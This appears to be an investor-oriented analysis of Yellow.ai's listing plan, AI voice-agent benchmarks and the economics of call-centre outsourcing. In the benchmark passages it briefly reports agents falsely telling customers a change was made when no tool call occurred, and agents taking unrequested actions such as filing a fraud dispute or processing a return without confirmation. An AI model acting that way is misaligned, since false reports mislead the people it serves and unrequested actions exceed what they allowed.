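Yellow.ai's figure for conversations stayed at 16 billion between December and August, while its figure for clients fell. If both sets of figures were current, the average client's volume rose by about 70%. More likely, Yellow.ai did not update one of the numbers. Its retention rate, the share of last year's revenue that the same clients are still paying this year, would show whether it is losing business. Bluerock's shareholders should look for that rate in the Form S-4.

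### The job cuts of 2025

Yellow.ai laid off 40 to 50 people in August 2025 and more than 100 in the last weeks of the year, or nearly 30% of its workforce, Outlook Business reported. Most of the later cuts were in engineering and product development. The company had also postponed or cancelled pay rises over the previous two years.

A spokesperson told Inc42 that the cuts were "difficult but necessary" for the move to agentic AI, and the company said its newer products need fewer people to set up and support. This explanation is plausible for setup and support jobs, because Nexus automates that kind of work, but it is weaker for the engineers and product developers who were cut. AI coding tools may have allowed a smaller team to do the same work, or Yellow.ai may have needed to save money, which would also explain the missing pay rises.

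In 2022 Yellow.ai had more than 900 workers and was announcing expansion in markets from Japan to Africa. The 2025 percentages imply that about 250 to 350 remained at the end of that year, depending on whether the 30% includes the August cuts. Layoffcheck also lists a cut of about 200 jobs in March 2023. The reported cuts total roughly 350, so at least another 200 people must have left in other ways. Yellow.ai may have hired since then, but even a medium-sized outsourcer that it bought could have more employees than Yellow.ai itself.

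### What clients and analysts report

Yellow.ai publishes results for three named clients on its investor page. It calls the results "validated" but does not say who validated them, so they are best read as the company's own measurements, with endorsements from clients it selected.

The strongest endorsement comes from Doug Mooneyham, a director at Waste Connections. He says that automating routine queries has saved "millions of dollars over the past year", and praises the voice agent that answers calls after hours. He made the claim under his own name, which gave him some reason to be careful. If Waste Connections pays Yellow.ai close to the average of $52,000, it keeps nearly all of the savings.

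Yellow.ai reports that at Ferrellgas, an American propane supplier, payments handled by AI rose by 200% and the number of human agents fell by half. It gives no starting point, so the first figure could mean a rise from 2% of payments to 6%, or from 20% to 60%. The second could refer to the whole call centre or to one small team. Joanne Reusch, the Ferrellgas director whom Yellow.ai quotes, doesn't mention either result. She calls VoiceX, Yellow.ai's earlier voice product, "a great tool for our customer service professionals", which is an odd description if it replaced half of them. Yellow.ai also prints the same two figures above a quotation from an analyst at the research firm Everest Group, which suggests that nobody checked the page carefully.

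The VIPdesk result is the most relevant to the acquisition plan because VIPdesk is itself an outsourcer. Yellow.ai reports 80% automation and 92% customer satisfaction there. VIPdesk's Kramp puts automation at "more than 70%" of customer interactions, but he means chat, which is easier to automate than phone calls. Neither automation figure shows how many customers had their problem solved and how many gave up.

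Analysts at Forrester and Gartner, two research firms that advise companies on buying technology, offer a more independent view. Forrester compared 14 platforms for automated customer service in the second quarter of 2026 and named Yellow.ai a "Strong Performer", its second-highest of four grades, below "Leader". Yellow.ai quotes Forrester in *Yellow.ai Named a Strong Performer in the Forrester Wave* as recommending the product to organisations that want quick results and want "to empower non-coders" to build applications. That would suit an outsourcer with few programmers. But Forrester was judging the software for potential buyers, so its grade doesn't show whether Yellow.ai could run a call centre.

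Gartner placed Yellow.ai among the "Challengers" in its 2025 comparison, a label it uses for suppliers that deliver well today but have a less convincing view of where the market is going. That criticism matters to investors because Yellow.ai is asking them to pay for its vision of the call centre's future.

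## How does an AI agent handle a call, and how often does it succeed?

The best AI agents complete about 95% of simple phone tasks, such as booking a dental appointment, and about 80% of more complicated ones in simulated calls. They do much worse on problems that require following a long internal rulebook, such as a bank's. Sellers report that up to about 70% of live calls end without involving a worker, but that figure doesn't show how many customers got what they called for.

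### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer phones a furniture shop to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday, and an AI agent answers for the shop.

Many AI agents handle a call with the chain of separate programs described earlier, which starts by transcribing the customer's words. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly, which saves time and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as the customer's tone. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 combines the two designs. Its voice model keeps the conversation going while a separate model does the reasoning and takes the actions, according to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, a methodology page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Yellow.ai may do something similar, which would explain how Nexus Vox can run voice and language together and still use outside models.

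Phone lines carry a narrow range of sound, and customers call from noisy places. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice models, found that real accents, emotion and noise cause recognition errors that tests on clean speech miss.

Such errors do the most damage when the agent checks the customer's identity. It usually has to match a name, an email address or an order number to the shop's records, and an order number with one wrong digit won't match. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared two speech recognisers that each got about one word in ten wrong. One preserved 87% of the exact values in the recordings, such as phone numbers, and the other 79%. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that identity checks were the main obstacle in simulated calls. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them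 letter by letter, and could do nothing else once the check failed. A shop can avoid some of these failures by recognising the customer's phone number or having the customer type the order number on the keypad.

Once the customer is identified, the agent follows the shop's written procedure, which might allow free changes until 48 hours before delivery and require a fee after that. The language model cannot change the order itself, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which the shop's order system carries out. One tool call fetches the order and another lists the available delivery slots. When the customer agrees to Thursday, a third books it.

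An agent can get the right result and still break the rules. *CXBench* (2026), a test for regulated customer service, gives the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. For a bank or an insurer, skipping such a step can breach regulations even if the customer is happy. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that agents led through a procedure drawn as a map of connected steps were more reliable than agents given one fixed set of instructions. Call centres already write procedures to train their workers, so an outsourcer would have a starting point for such maps.

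The agent then tells the customer what it has done, but this may not be true. Ray and colleagues recorded an agent that said "I've updated your shipping address" when it had made no tool call. Earlier mistakes can also build up, according to the summary of a QCon AI talk by Sierra's researchers, *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026). One misheard word leads to a failed lookup, and the agent then takes the wrong action.

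If the agent can't complete the request, it should hand the call to a worker and pass on who the customer is and what they want, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. Artificial Analysis marks a handover as a failure if the agent misstates the problem or what the customer wants done about it.

Nearly every step adds delay. People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the models that do best on customer service tasks take between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds to start speaking. More reasoning can lengthen the delay. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got 71% of spoken reasoning questions right on its lowest setting, with a delay of about one second, and 97% on its highest, with a delay of three seconds. Lookups in a client's older computer systems can add more seconds, which agents often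 fill with a phrase like "let me check that for you".

Yellow.ai says Vox starts to reply within 0.4 seconds, which looks ambitious beside these figures. Deepslate Opal, the fastest model on the leaderboard also scored on customer service tasks, takes 0.44 seconds and completes fewer than one task in five. Yellow.ai may be timing easier questions, or counting a filler phrase as the start of the reply.

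An agent must also stay silent when a customer pauses partway through reading out an order number. Ray and colleagues found that one voice agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXSI, interrupted customers nearly once per turn. The newest models have largely stopped doing this. Grok Voice 3.0, a later model from the same company, scored 97% on a separate test of pauses and interruptions (Riley, 2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*).

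### Containment and resolution

A contact is contained if no worker joins it, and resolved if the customer's problem is solved. Suppose the furniture shop's agent tells a customer that their delivery has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, but never changes the booking. The customer hangs up satisfied, and the shop's software records a contained call. The sofa still arrives on Tuesday, when nobody is home. The customer calls again and reaches a worker, who fixes the problem. The shop has paid for two calls and a wasted delivery, and its report shows a containment rate of 50%, even though the contained call didn't resolve the customer's problem.

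Customers who give up also count as contained, so a client can raise its containment rate by making workers harder to reach, without improving the agent.

The choice of which calls to count matters just as much. Imagine that 100 customers phone. Ten hang up before they have explained what they want, and the system sends another 20 straight to workers because their requests are on a list of difficult topics. The AI agent tries to help the other 70. It passes 15 of them to workers and finishes 55 calls alone, but solves the problem in only 45 of those. A seller could describe the same day in any of these ways:

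| What the seller counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the agent finished alone, out of those it tried | 55 of 70 | 79% |
| Calls that no worker joined, out of all calls | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| Problems solved, out of calls the agent tried | 45 of 70 | 64% |
| Problems solved by the agent, out of all calls | 45 of 100 | 45% |

All four figures are accurate, and a seller could call any of them the "automation rate", so a product advertised at 45% may be better than one advertised at 79%. The last figure is the best measure of how much of a call centre's work the software can take over.

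Published success rates seldom come with a definition. Ringg, a company that builds voice agents, has agents that resolve "up to 65%" of calls, according to an OpenAI customer story reported in SnipVote's *Ringg’s AI agents resolve up to 65% of customer calls with OpenAI* (2026). "Up to" suggests that this is the best client's result, not the average. Yellow.ai advertises a "success rate" of 98.9% for Nexus, but the small print on *Introducing NEXUS* refers to tool calls. A tool call can succeed technically and still book the wrong day. Even if the agent always made the right tool calls, at that rate a task that needed ten of them would finish without a failure only about 90% of the time, assuming failures were independent.

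### How agents score in tests

Tests avoid the problem of definitions because the tester knows in advance what should happen. The best-known family of tests began in June 2024 with tau-bench, published by Sierra, which sells AI agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test works for an invented company with its own policies and database. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state, regardless of how pleasant the conversation was.

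The current version, described in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds phone calls and large collections of company documents. The phone test, τ-Voice, has 278 tasks for an online shop, an airline and a telecoms company. It uses synthetic customer voices with a range of accents, and adds traffic noise, coughs, interruptions and phone-line distortion.

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026. The agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks on clean lines with American accents, and between 26% and 38% in realistic conditions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Accents affected some models far more than others. When customers had varied accents, the completion rate of xAI's agent on the retail tasks fell from 48% to 30%, while that of Google's fell by one percentage point.

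Transcription errors caused only some of the failures. Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 and the simulated customer for the other 14. Of the agents' failures, 29 began with a logical error, 26 with a transcription error and 12 with a false statement.

Those scores are already out of date. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, largely because voice models became able to reason before answering. A model called Phonic 1 has since reached 79.9% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, close to GPT-5's score in text.

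A model's score on the same test can vary a good deal with the set-up. Sierra's 67% was for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, but *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis gave that model 52.1%. A lead of a few points therefore means little unless the same tester ran both models. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a second version of τ-Voice, whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

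In another of the firm's tests, volunteers phone two unnamed systems with the same request, such as ordering two different pizzas and a side dish for under $45, and then choose the one they preferred. Artificial Analysis checks separately whether the system placed the right order. Grok Voice 3.0 succeeded 94.8% of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a chained system from the voice company ElevenLabs succeeded 90.5% of the time, ahead of several speech-to-speech models. That result weakens Ravinutala's case against "Frankenstein's monster" designs, at least for simple requests.

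The volunteers liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its lowest setting best, even though it completed only about 75% of its tasks. People evidently judge a call by how it felt, and may not know that the agent got the order wrong. A satisfaction survey straight after a call has the same weakness, so the 92% score that Yellow.ai reports for VIPdesk is poor evidence that customers' problems were solved.

Most of this testing is in English. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026) summarises a test in which the software company ServiceNow ran six voice systems through 213 business scenarios in nine languages. Accuracy in the other languages averaged 17 points below English. The gap was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. Yellow.ai advertises at least 135 languages, and many of its clients are in Asia, so average scores for English calls could overstate how well its agents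 perform there. An outsourcer with mostly American customers would be easier to automate.

The hardest test in the family is τ-Banking, in which the agent works for an invented bank and has to find the relevant rules itself among 698 documents. A typical task draws on about 19 documents and needs nine or ten tool calls. For instance, a customer might want to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, and the order matters because one request affects the other. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best model working in text completed 25.5% of the tasks when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which probably do better.

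Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra launched the test, the best score was about 40% even when agents were given exactly the documents they needed. Weaker agents searched once at the start and didn't search again when the customer brought up something new. Some did everything that was asked but also took steps nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card.

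| Test | Type of contact | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' test with volunteers | Simple bookings and orders by phone | 94.8% |
| τ-Voice, first version | Returns, flight changes and phone plans, with simulated customers | 79.9% |
| EVA-Bench, in English | More than 200 business scenarios by phone | 74% |
| τ-Banking | Bank requests in text, with rules spread over many documents | 37.4% |

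Simulated customers have perfect memories and, as Ray and colleagues admit, more patience than real people, which could push the results up. The agents also had no history with the invented companies, which could push the results down, because a real client can spend months correcting an agent's mistakes on the requests it gets most often.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A call centre gets the same request thousands of times, so it needs an agent that handles that request correctly every time. If an agent succeeds on 95% of tries, and each try is independent, the chance that it gets the request right for eight customers in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With a success rate of 80% the chance is about 17%, and with 99% it is about 92%.

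Testers measure how consistently an agent succeeds by running each task several times and counting only the tasks where every run succeeds. On the τ-Banking benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6% on four tries in a row.

That second figure is poor, but much better than it would be if the agent were equally likely to succeed at every task. With an independent 37.4% chance on each try, it would pass only 2% of tasks four times in a row. The real result is about what one would expect if the agent always succeeded on a fifth of the tasks and succeeded about a fifth of the time on the others. So some requests are safe to automate even when the average score is poor. To find out which, the call centre needs a record of real calls and their outcomes. An outsourcer has such records, although they may belong to its clients.

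### What happened when companies tried it

The largest recent deployment with published numbers is at Starlink, the satellite internet service, where Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day in several languages. SpaceXSI told Riley that roughly 70% of calls, or 14,000 a day, are "resolved" without a human stepping in, which leaves about 6,000 to be handled some other way. It also said that one in four sales calls ends in a purchase. The company gave no sign of having checked whether customers' problems were solved, so the 70% is a containment rate, which only measures how many calls the AI handled without a human. SpaceX owns both Starlink and SpaceXSI, so the seller is reporting on its own sister business. Even so, 14,000 calls a day is too many to be just a demonstration.

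Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most cited example of both success and failure. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer chats in the first month, the work of 700 full-time workers, and that customers were as satisfied as before. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, draws the lesson that complicated cases need experts.

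The original figure of 700 measured an amount of work, so the headline of Chum's article is wrong that Klarna dismissed 700 employees. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, contrary to the popular account that it gave up on AI. In November 2025 it put the assistant's workload at 853 full-time workers, more than before the change of course. Klarna now says that AI handles routine requests and people handle the rest, which is less automation than it promised in 2024 but still a large reduction in human work.

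In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to keep up. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. Its mistake seems to have been cutting jobs based on early containment figures, before it knew whether the workload had fallen.

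None of these cases had a control group. The best controlled evidence is about software that helps workers instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a business software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. The assistant was primitive by current standards, so a modern one might help more.

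L'Oréal's experience suggests that some of the time spent on a case goes to navigating software. Advisers at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now they type a request and the software does the clicking. L'Oréal reports that its AI tools have cut the time to handle a case by 64%. An outsourcer that did nearly as well could serve its clients with far fewer hours of work while a person still spoke to every customer. This is a less risky way to save money than full automation, and Yellow.ai could use it for the calls its agents can't finish.

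### Which contacts are easy to automate

Both the tests and the deployments indicate that order tracking, appointments, simple payments and changes of address or delivery date are good candidates for an AI agent. In these calls, the customer wants one thing, the rules are short, and the client's systems can confirm that the agent completed the task.

Calls are harder when the customer has to do part of the work. This is common in technical support, because the agent can't see the customer's router or press its buttons. *DuplexWorld* (2026), another test of voice agents, cites an earlier finding that success rates in text conversations fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone. Disputes, exceptions and requests that involve several policies are harder still, as the banking results show. So are calls from people in distress, who may need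 somebody with the authority to bend a rule.

An outsourcer's simple calls are also its shorter ones. If 70 of every 100 calls are simple and last 4 minutes each, and the other 30 are difficult and last 10, the simple calls take 280 minutes and the difficult ones 300. An AI agent that resolved every simple call would handle 70% of the calls but only 48% of the work. The remaining workers would handle only difficult calls, and might need more training and higher pay.

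### What a call costs

SpaceXSI charges 8 cents a minute for Grok Voice 3.0, so a four-minute call costs 32 cents. That price excludes the phone line, which costs about a cent a minute, and the work of building and supervising the agent. Other sellers charge by result. Sierra charges roughly $0.99 to $1.50 per successful resolution, according to Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*.

A worker's cost depends mostly on the country. An American customer service worker earns about $21 an hour, and might cost an employer $30 including benefits, supervision and office space. If a worker in a cheaper country costs $12 an hour, and both spend 70% of their paid time talking to customers, a four-minute call costs about $2.90 in the United States and $1.15 abroad.

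The table applies these assumptions to the 100 calls described above. The AI agent resolves the 70 simple ones and spends two minutes on each of the other 30 before handing it over.

| Who handles the 100 calls | With workers at $30 an hour | With workers at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Workers only | $414 | $166 |
| AI agent at 8 cents a minute, then workers | $241 | $113 |
| AI agent at $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, then workers | $284 to $319 | $155 to $191 |

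With the cheap agent, the average cost per call falls from $4.14 to $2.41 in the United States and from $1.66 to $1.13 abroad. An outsourcer with low-paid workers would save almost nothing or lose money if it bought its agent at Sierra's prices. To save much, it would need to get the software for close to what it costs to run, a price Yellow.ai could offer to a call centre it owned.

Running costs may fall further, because routine calls don't need the most expensive models. LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents, tested language models on 100 hotel reception scenarios in August 2026. In its *Benchmarks*, the company recommended Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model that passed 82% of the scenarios at a fraction of the price of comparable models. For an outsourcer with low-paid workers, though, unresolved calls could soon matter more than the price of the model. If 10 of the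 70 simple calls were contained but not resolved, and each of those customers called back and spent 10 minutes with a worker, the extra $29 would cancel more than half of the saving in the cheaper country.

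## How do outsourcing call centres make money?

Outsourcers sell their workers' time for a little more than it costs them. The large call centre operators keep about 13 to 15 cents of every dollar clients pay, before interest, tax and one-off costs. Under traditional pricing, clients benefit more than the outsourcer when the work gets faster, and many clients can cancel at short notice. Sales at Teleperformance and Concentrix, two of the largest operators, have begun to shrink slightly. But the market forecast that Yellow.ai presents to investors implies that spending on human-run outsourcing will keep growing until 2035.

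### What the outsourcer provides

A client that outsources its customer service keeps control of its products, its rules and usually its computer systems. The outsourcer recruits and trains the workers, provides desks and equipment, and makes sure enough people are on shift when customers call. It hires according to forecasts of call numbers. According to Concentrix's annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to November 2025, clients might not guarantee a minimum volume. If fewer customers call than expected, the outsourcer can end up paying workers who have no calls to answer.

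Outsourcers do much of their work where wages are low. Concentrix has about 455,000 workers in 74 countries, and more than half of its workers are in Asia and the Pacific. TaskUs, a smaller American outsourcer, has 58% of its roughly 65,500 people in the Philippines, according to its *Form 10-K*.

Large operators typically spend about two thirds of their revenue on wages and benefits. At a profit margin of around 15%, that is nearly 80% of their costs. Most of their other costs are for buildings, computers and phone lines. Concentrix's annual revenue is about $21,600 per worker, half of what a typical American customer service worker earns in a year, so it could pay American wages to only a small part of its workforce.

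Outsourcers also spend heavily to replace workers who leave. At TaskUs, 26.6% of workers with more than 180 days of service resigned in 2025. That figure leaves out dismissals and everyone who quit in the first six months, when turnover in call centres is usually highest. Concentrix gives no rate but describes high attrition as a feature of the industry. An AI agent would save some of this recruitment and training cost as well as wages.

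### Who gains when the work gets faster?

An outsourcer can charge for each hour its workers are on duty, each minute they spend with customers, each contact they handle or each case they resolve. The pricing method determines who benefits from better software.

Suppose an outsourcer answers 700 calls that last six minutes each, a total of 70 hours. If workers spend 70% of their paid time on calls, the outsourcer must pay for 100 hours of work, which cost $1,200 at $12 an hour. The client starts by paying $1,400 under each method in the table, so the outsourcer makes $200, a margin of 14%. The outsourcer then gives its workers an AI assistant that shortens the average call to four and a half minutes. It now needs only 75 paid hours, and its costs fall to $900, ignoring the price of the software.

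| The client pays for | Price | Client's bill after the change | Outsourcer's profit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | $14 | $1,050 | $150 |
| Minutes of conversation | 33.3 cents | $1,050 | $150 |
| Calls | $2 | $1,400 | $500 |
| Resolved cases (80% of calls) | $2.50 | $1,400 | $500 |

With hourly or per-minute pricing, the client saves $350 and the outsourcer loses a quarter of its profit. The outsourcer's margin is still 14%, so its business can shrink without its margin falling. Per-minute pricing is riskier for the outsourcer than hourly pricing because it has to pay for the time workers spend waiting. If it failed to cut the 25 hours it no longer needed, it would make a $150 loss.

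A price per call lets the outsourcer keep the whole saving, but it also rewards workers for rushing. A customer whose problem isn't solved may call back, and the outsourcer collects another $2. A price per resolved case removes that incentive, but the two sides have to agree on what "resolved" means, and the outsourcer bears the cost of difficult cases, such as a wave of complaints about a faulty product.

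Even then, the extra profit may last only until the contract comes up for renewal, when competitors with similar software can offer a lower price. TaskUs' contracts typically run for one to three years.

Concentrix generally bases the prices in its multi-year contracts on local labour costs. Some contracts add bonuses or penalties for customer satisfaction and efficiency, but these amount to less than 1% of its revenue, so its clients are still mostly buying labour. TaskUs has some protection against sudden drops in work, because its fees are generally subject to minimums and maximums tied to the client's forecast. But according to *TaskUs, Inc. (NASDAQ: TASK) – Q4 2025 Earnings*, deltasheets' blog summary of a call with investors, TaskUs's managers warned that automation could produce bad "short-term revenue headlines", though they expected better margins later.

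### How easily clients can leave

Many of Concentrix's clients can end their contracts for any reason with limited notice. Some of TaskUs' clients can do the same, with or without a penalty. Having two years left on such a contract therefore does not guarantee two years of revenue.

Large clients tend to stay. Concentrix's 30 largest have been with it for an average of 16 years, although that average leaves out clients that have left. Clients can also stay but send less work. TaskUs generally isn't its clients' only supplier, so they can shift calls to a competitor without cancelling anything.

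Losing one big client can badly hurt a smaller outsourcer. Concentrix has more than 2,000 clients, and the top five provide about 19% of its revenue. TaskUs has about 200, and its top five provide 45%. Meta alone accounts for 26%, a share TaskUs expects to fall during 2026, as MarketBeat reported. The outsourcers Yellow.ai could afford would be much smaller than TaskUs, and might depend even more on a few clients. Concentrix reports that large companies are moving their work to fewer, bigger suppliers. This could make small outsourcers cheaper to buy, but it could also make their revenue less secure.

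### The listed outsourcers in 2025 and 2026

| | Teleperformance | Concentrix | TaskUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €7.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $9.8 billion in the year to November 2025 | $1.18 billion in 2025 |
| Latest change from a year earlier | Down 1.2% in July to September 2026, at constant exchange rates and scope | Down 1.2% in June to August 2026 | Up 19% in 2025 |
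| Margin | About 14.6% before interest, tax and amortisation (2026 target) | 14.8% EBITDA, or 12.6% after depreciation (June to August 2026) | 21.0% EBITDA (2025) |

These margins are "recurring" or "adjusted", meaning the companies leave out costs they consider exceptional. They also aren't strictly comparable, because EBITDA ignores the cost of wear on buildings and equipment. TaskUs' higher margin is probably partly due to its workforce in the Philippines and its focus on chat and other written channels, where one worker can serve several customers at once. Only 21% of its customer service revenue comes purely from phone calls.

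AI is already reducing some outsourced work, but at Teleperformance, which now calls itself TP, the damage has been greatest in content moderation, not in the customer service that Yellow.ai wants to automate. The company's Trust & Safety workers check posts and videos for social media companies, and software is taking over that work faster than the company expected. Without that business, Teleperformance would have grown by 2.0% in the third quarter, according to *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d’affaires 2026* (2026) from the French financial site ABC Bourse. Revenue from ordinary customer service still grew by a low single-digit percentage, and back-office work grew by more than 10%.

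TP, formerly Teleperformance, now expects its 2026 revenue to fall by 1.5% to 2.5% on a comparable basis, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). Its shares fell 15% the day after it cut the forecast, and the headline of BFM Bourse's *Victime expiatoire de l'IA, l'ex-Teleperformance TP livre une croissance décevante* links the fall to fear of AI. The shares had earlier fallen 13% after Concentrix published results, according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance chute de -13% après les résultats de Concentrix*, so investors seem to treat bad news from one outsourcer as bad news for the others.

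Concentrix's revenue grew by 2.2% in its 2025 financial year, then began to fall in 2026. It forecast revenue of about $2.44 billion for the quarter to November, more than 4% below the year before. Its managers blamed clients' AI projects, cuts to customer support by two very large technology clients, and the move of work to cheaper countries. That move alone reduced revenue by about 3%, according to StockStory's *Why Concentrix (CNXC) Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

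Offshoring has such a large effect because it lowers the price of every hour worked. At the hourly costs assumed earlier, $30 in the United States and $12 abroad, an outsourcer with a 14% margin charges about $35 an hour for an American worker and $14 for a foreign one. The client saves 60% without any automation, so Yellow.ai has to compete with cheap foreign labour.

In September 2026 all of Concentrix's shares together were worth about $1.5 billion, or 15% of its yearly revenue. In May 2025 the shares held by outside investors alone were worth $2.9 billion. A share cost $25.73 on 30 September 2026, about 2.3 times the adjusted profit of $11.03 per share that the company forecast for the year. The price is low partly because Concentrix has large debts, but investors evidently also doubt that its profits will last.

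Concentrix has bought more than 20 companies, and its accounts now show large losses on those purchases. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets, and the buyer has to write it down when it no longer expects to earn it back. Concentrix wrote off $1.52 billion of goodwill in late 2025, according to Rallies.ai's *Concentrix Incurs $1.523B Goodwill Impairment*, and another $1.05 billion in the quarter to August 2026. Together, the write-downs exceed the company's stock market value. They use no cash, and a falling share price can trigger them, so they reflect investors' pessimism as well as the quality of the purchases.

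TaskUs grew much faster in 2025, but in February 2026 TaskUs forecast growth of only about 2% to 5% for the year.

### What outsourcers count as AI revenue

All three companies sell their own AI products. At the end of September 2026, Teleperformance had about 1,400 projects that included AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and over 35% of its clients used at least one of its AI products. ABC Bourse points out that it is still unclear how much these contribute to revenue.

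Concentrix sells iX Hello, which lets clients build virtual assistants, and iX Hero, which supports workers during calls and can make their pronunciation clearer. It spends about 1% of its revenue, or nearly $100 million a year, on technology, including these products. That is almost three times Yellow.ai's revenue, so Yellow.ai would be entering an industry that already has AI.

More than half of Concentrix's revenue comes from business lines that it launched in the past three years, many of them involving AI, and these are growing by 30% a year, according to StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026). Since total revenue fell by 1.2%, the older lines must have shrunk by about a fifth. Part of that decline is probably due to clients moving from an old service to a new one. Still, the figures suggest that what clients buy can change rapidly while total revenue stays fairly flat.

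"AI revenue" can also come from human work for AI developers, such as labelling images and rating a model's answers, rather than from automation. Much of TaskUs' AI services revenue comes from this kind of work. That revenue grew by nearly 59% in 2025, to more than $200 million, according to Quartr's *Taskus (TASK) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Its customer service revenue, calculated from the percentages in its annual report, grew by about 9%.

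Fusion CX, an Indian outsourcer with revenue of 18.2 billion rupees (roughly $200 million), expects AI-enabled services to rise from 10% to 25% of its revenue within 12 to 18 months. Rediff's *Fusion CX Eyes Major Growth With AI, Prepares For IPO* (2026) describes a similar focus on preparing data for AI models. A buyer looking for an outsourcer that has already automated its call centres would need to separate automation revenue from data-preparation revenue.

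### Do Yellow.ai's market figures support its plan?

Yellow.ai's managers expect the shift from human to AI customer service to be one of the "largest enterprise reallocations of the coming decade". In the August announcement, they put the outsourcing market at $384 billion today and $906 billion in 2035, and expect its "AI agent sub-segment" to grow from $12 billion to $295 billion. Neither the announcement nor the company's investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, gives a source for these figures, so investors cannot check the calculations behind them.

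The stated growth rate of about 43% a year for AI agents is correct if the forecast covers nine years, from 2026 to 2035. A sub-segment should lie inside the total, so subtracting it gives the rest of the market:

| | 2026 | 2035 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outsourcing | $384 billion | $906 billion | 10.0% |
| AI agents | $12 billion | $295 billion | 43% |
| Everything else | $372 billion | $611 billion | 5.7% |

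Spending on everything except AI agents grows by $239 billion. If the total excluded AI agents, conventional outsourcing would grow faster, by 10% a year. Either way, the forecast shows AI taking a larger share of a growing market, rather than money moving from conventional outsourcing to AI. Growth of 5.7% might not create more jobs, since rising wages could absorb much of it. But it doesn't support the idea that outsourcers must automate because their existing business is about to disappear.

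The largest operators' recent results look worse than the forecast. Conventional outsourcing would have to grow by nearly 6% a year to match it, but revenue at Teleperformance and Concentrix is falling. Together these two earn a little over $20 billion a year, a small part of the total. The $384 billion also covers bookkeeping, personnel administration and other office work, so Yellow.ai's present products address only part of it.

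Figures for AI agents depend heavily on what they include. Yellow.ai's revenue is about 0.3% of the $12 billion figure, and Sierra's was about 1% in late 2025. Concentrix expects its newer business lines to bring in more than $6 billion next year, which would be more than half of the $12 billion if all of it were counted as AI.

At 99 cents per resolved request, the price Intercom has charged, AI agents would have to resolve almost 300 billion requests a year to bring in the $295 billion in revenue forecast for 2035. That is more than 30 requests for every person on Earth. The agents will do other office work too, and some of it will cost more than answering a customer. But competition should also push prices down, and the agents would then have to do even more work to reach the same revenue.

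Yellow.ai also states that people still answer roughly 85% of customer service calls. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how many calls AI agents could take over. The other 15% may include old keypad menus that read out a bank balance, and it is unclear how calls that start with a machine and end with a worker are counted. The figure also appears to cover customer service calls in general, including the many that companies answer with their own staff. Those calls are potential business for Yellow.ai's software, but the company would not gain them by buying an outsourcer.

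## Why buy a call centre instead of selling it software?

Owning an outsourcer would let Yellow.ai collect what clients now pay for human work, which is far more than they pay for software. But the purchase pays off only if clients keep paying close to the old price after AI agents take over much of the work. If clients pay by the hour, successful automation can make a profitable call centre lose money. At the prices small outsourcers usually fetch, the merger could fund between one and about six purchases, depending on redemptions.

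In its August merger announcement, Yellow.ai listed "BPO roll-ups" (buying and combining outsourcing companies) as a source of growth, alongside organic growth and AI models for particular industries. Venture capital firms have made a similar case for buying accounting and law firms, so the arguments and objections are already familiar.

### Wage budgets are bigger than software budgets

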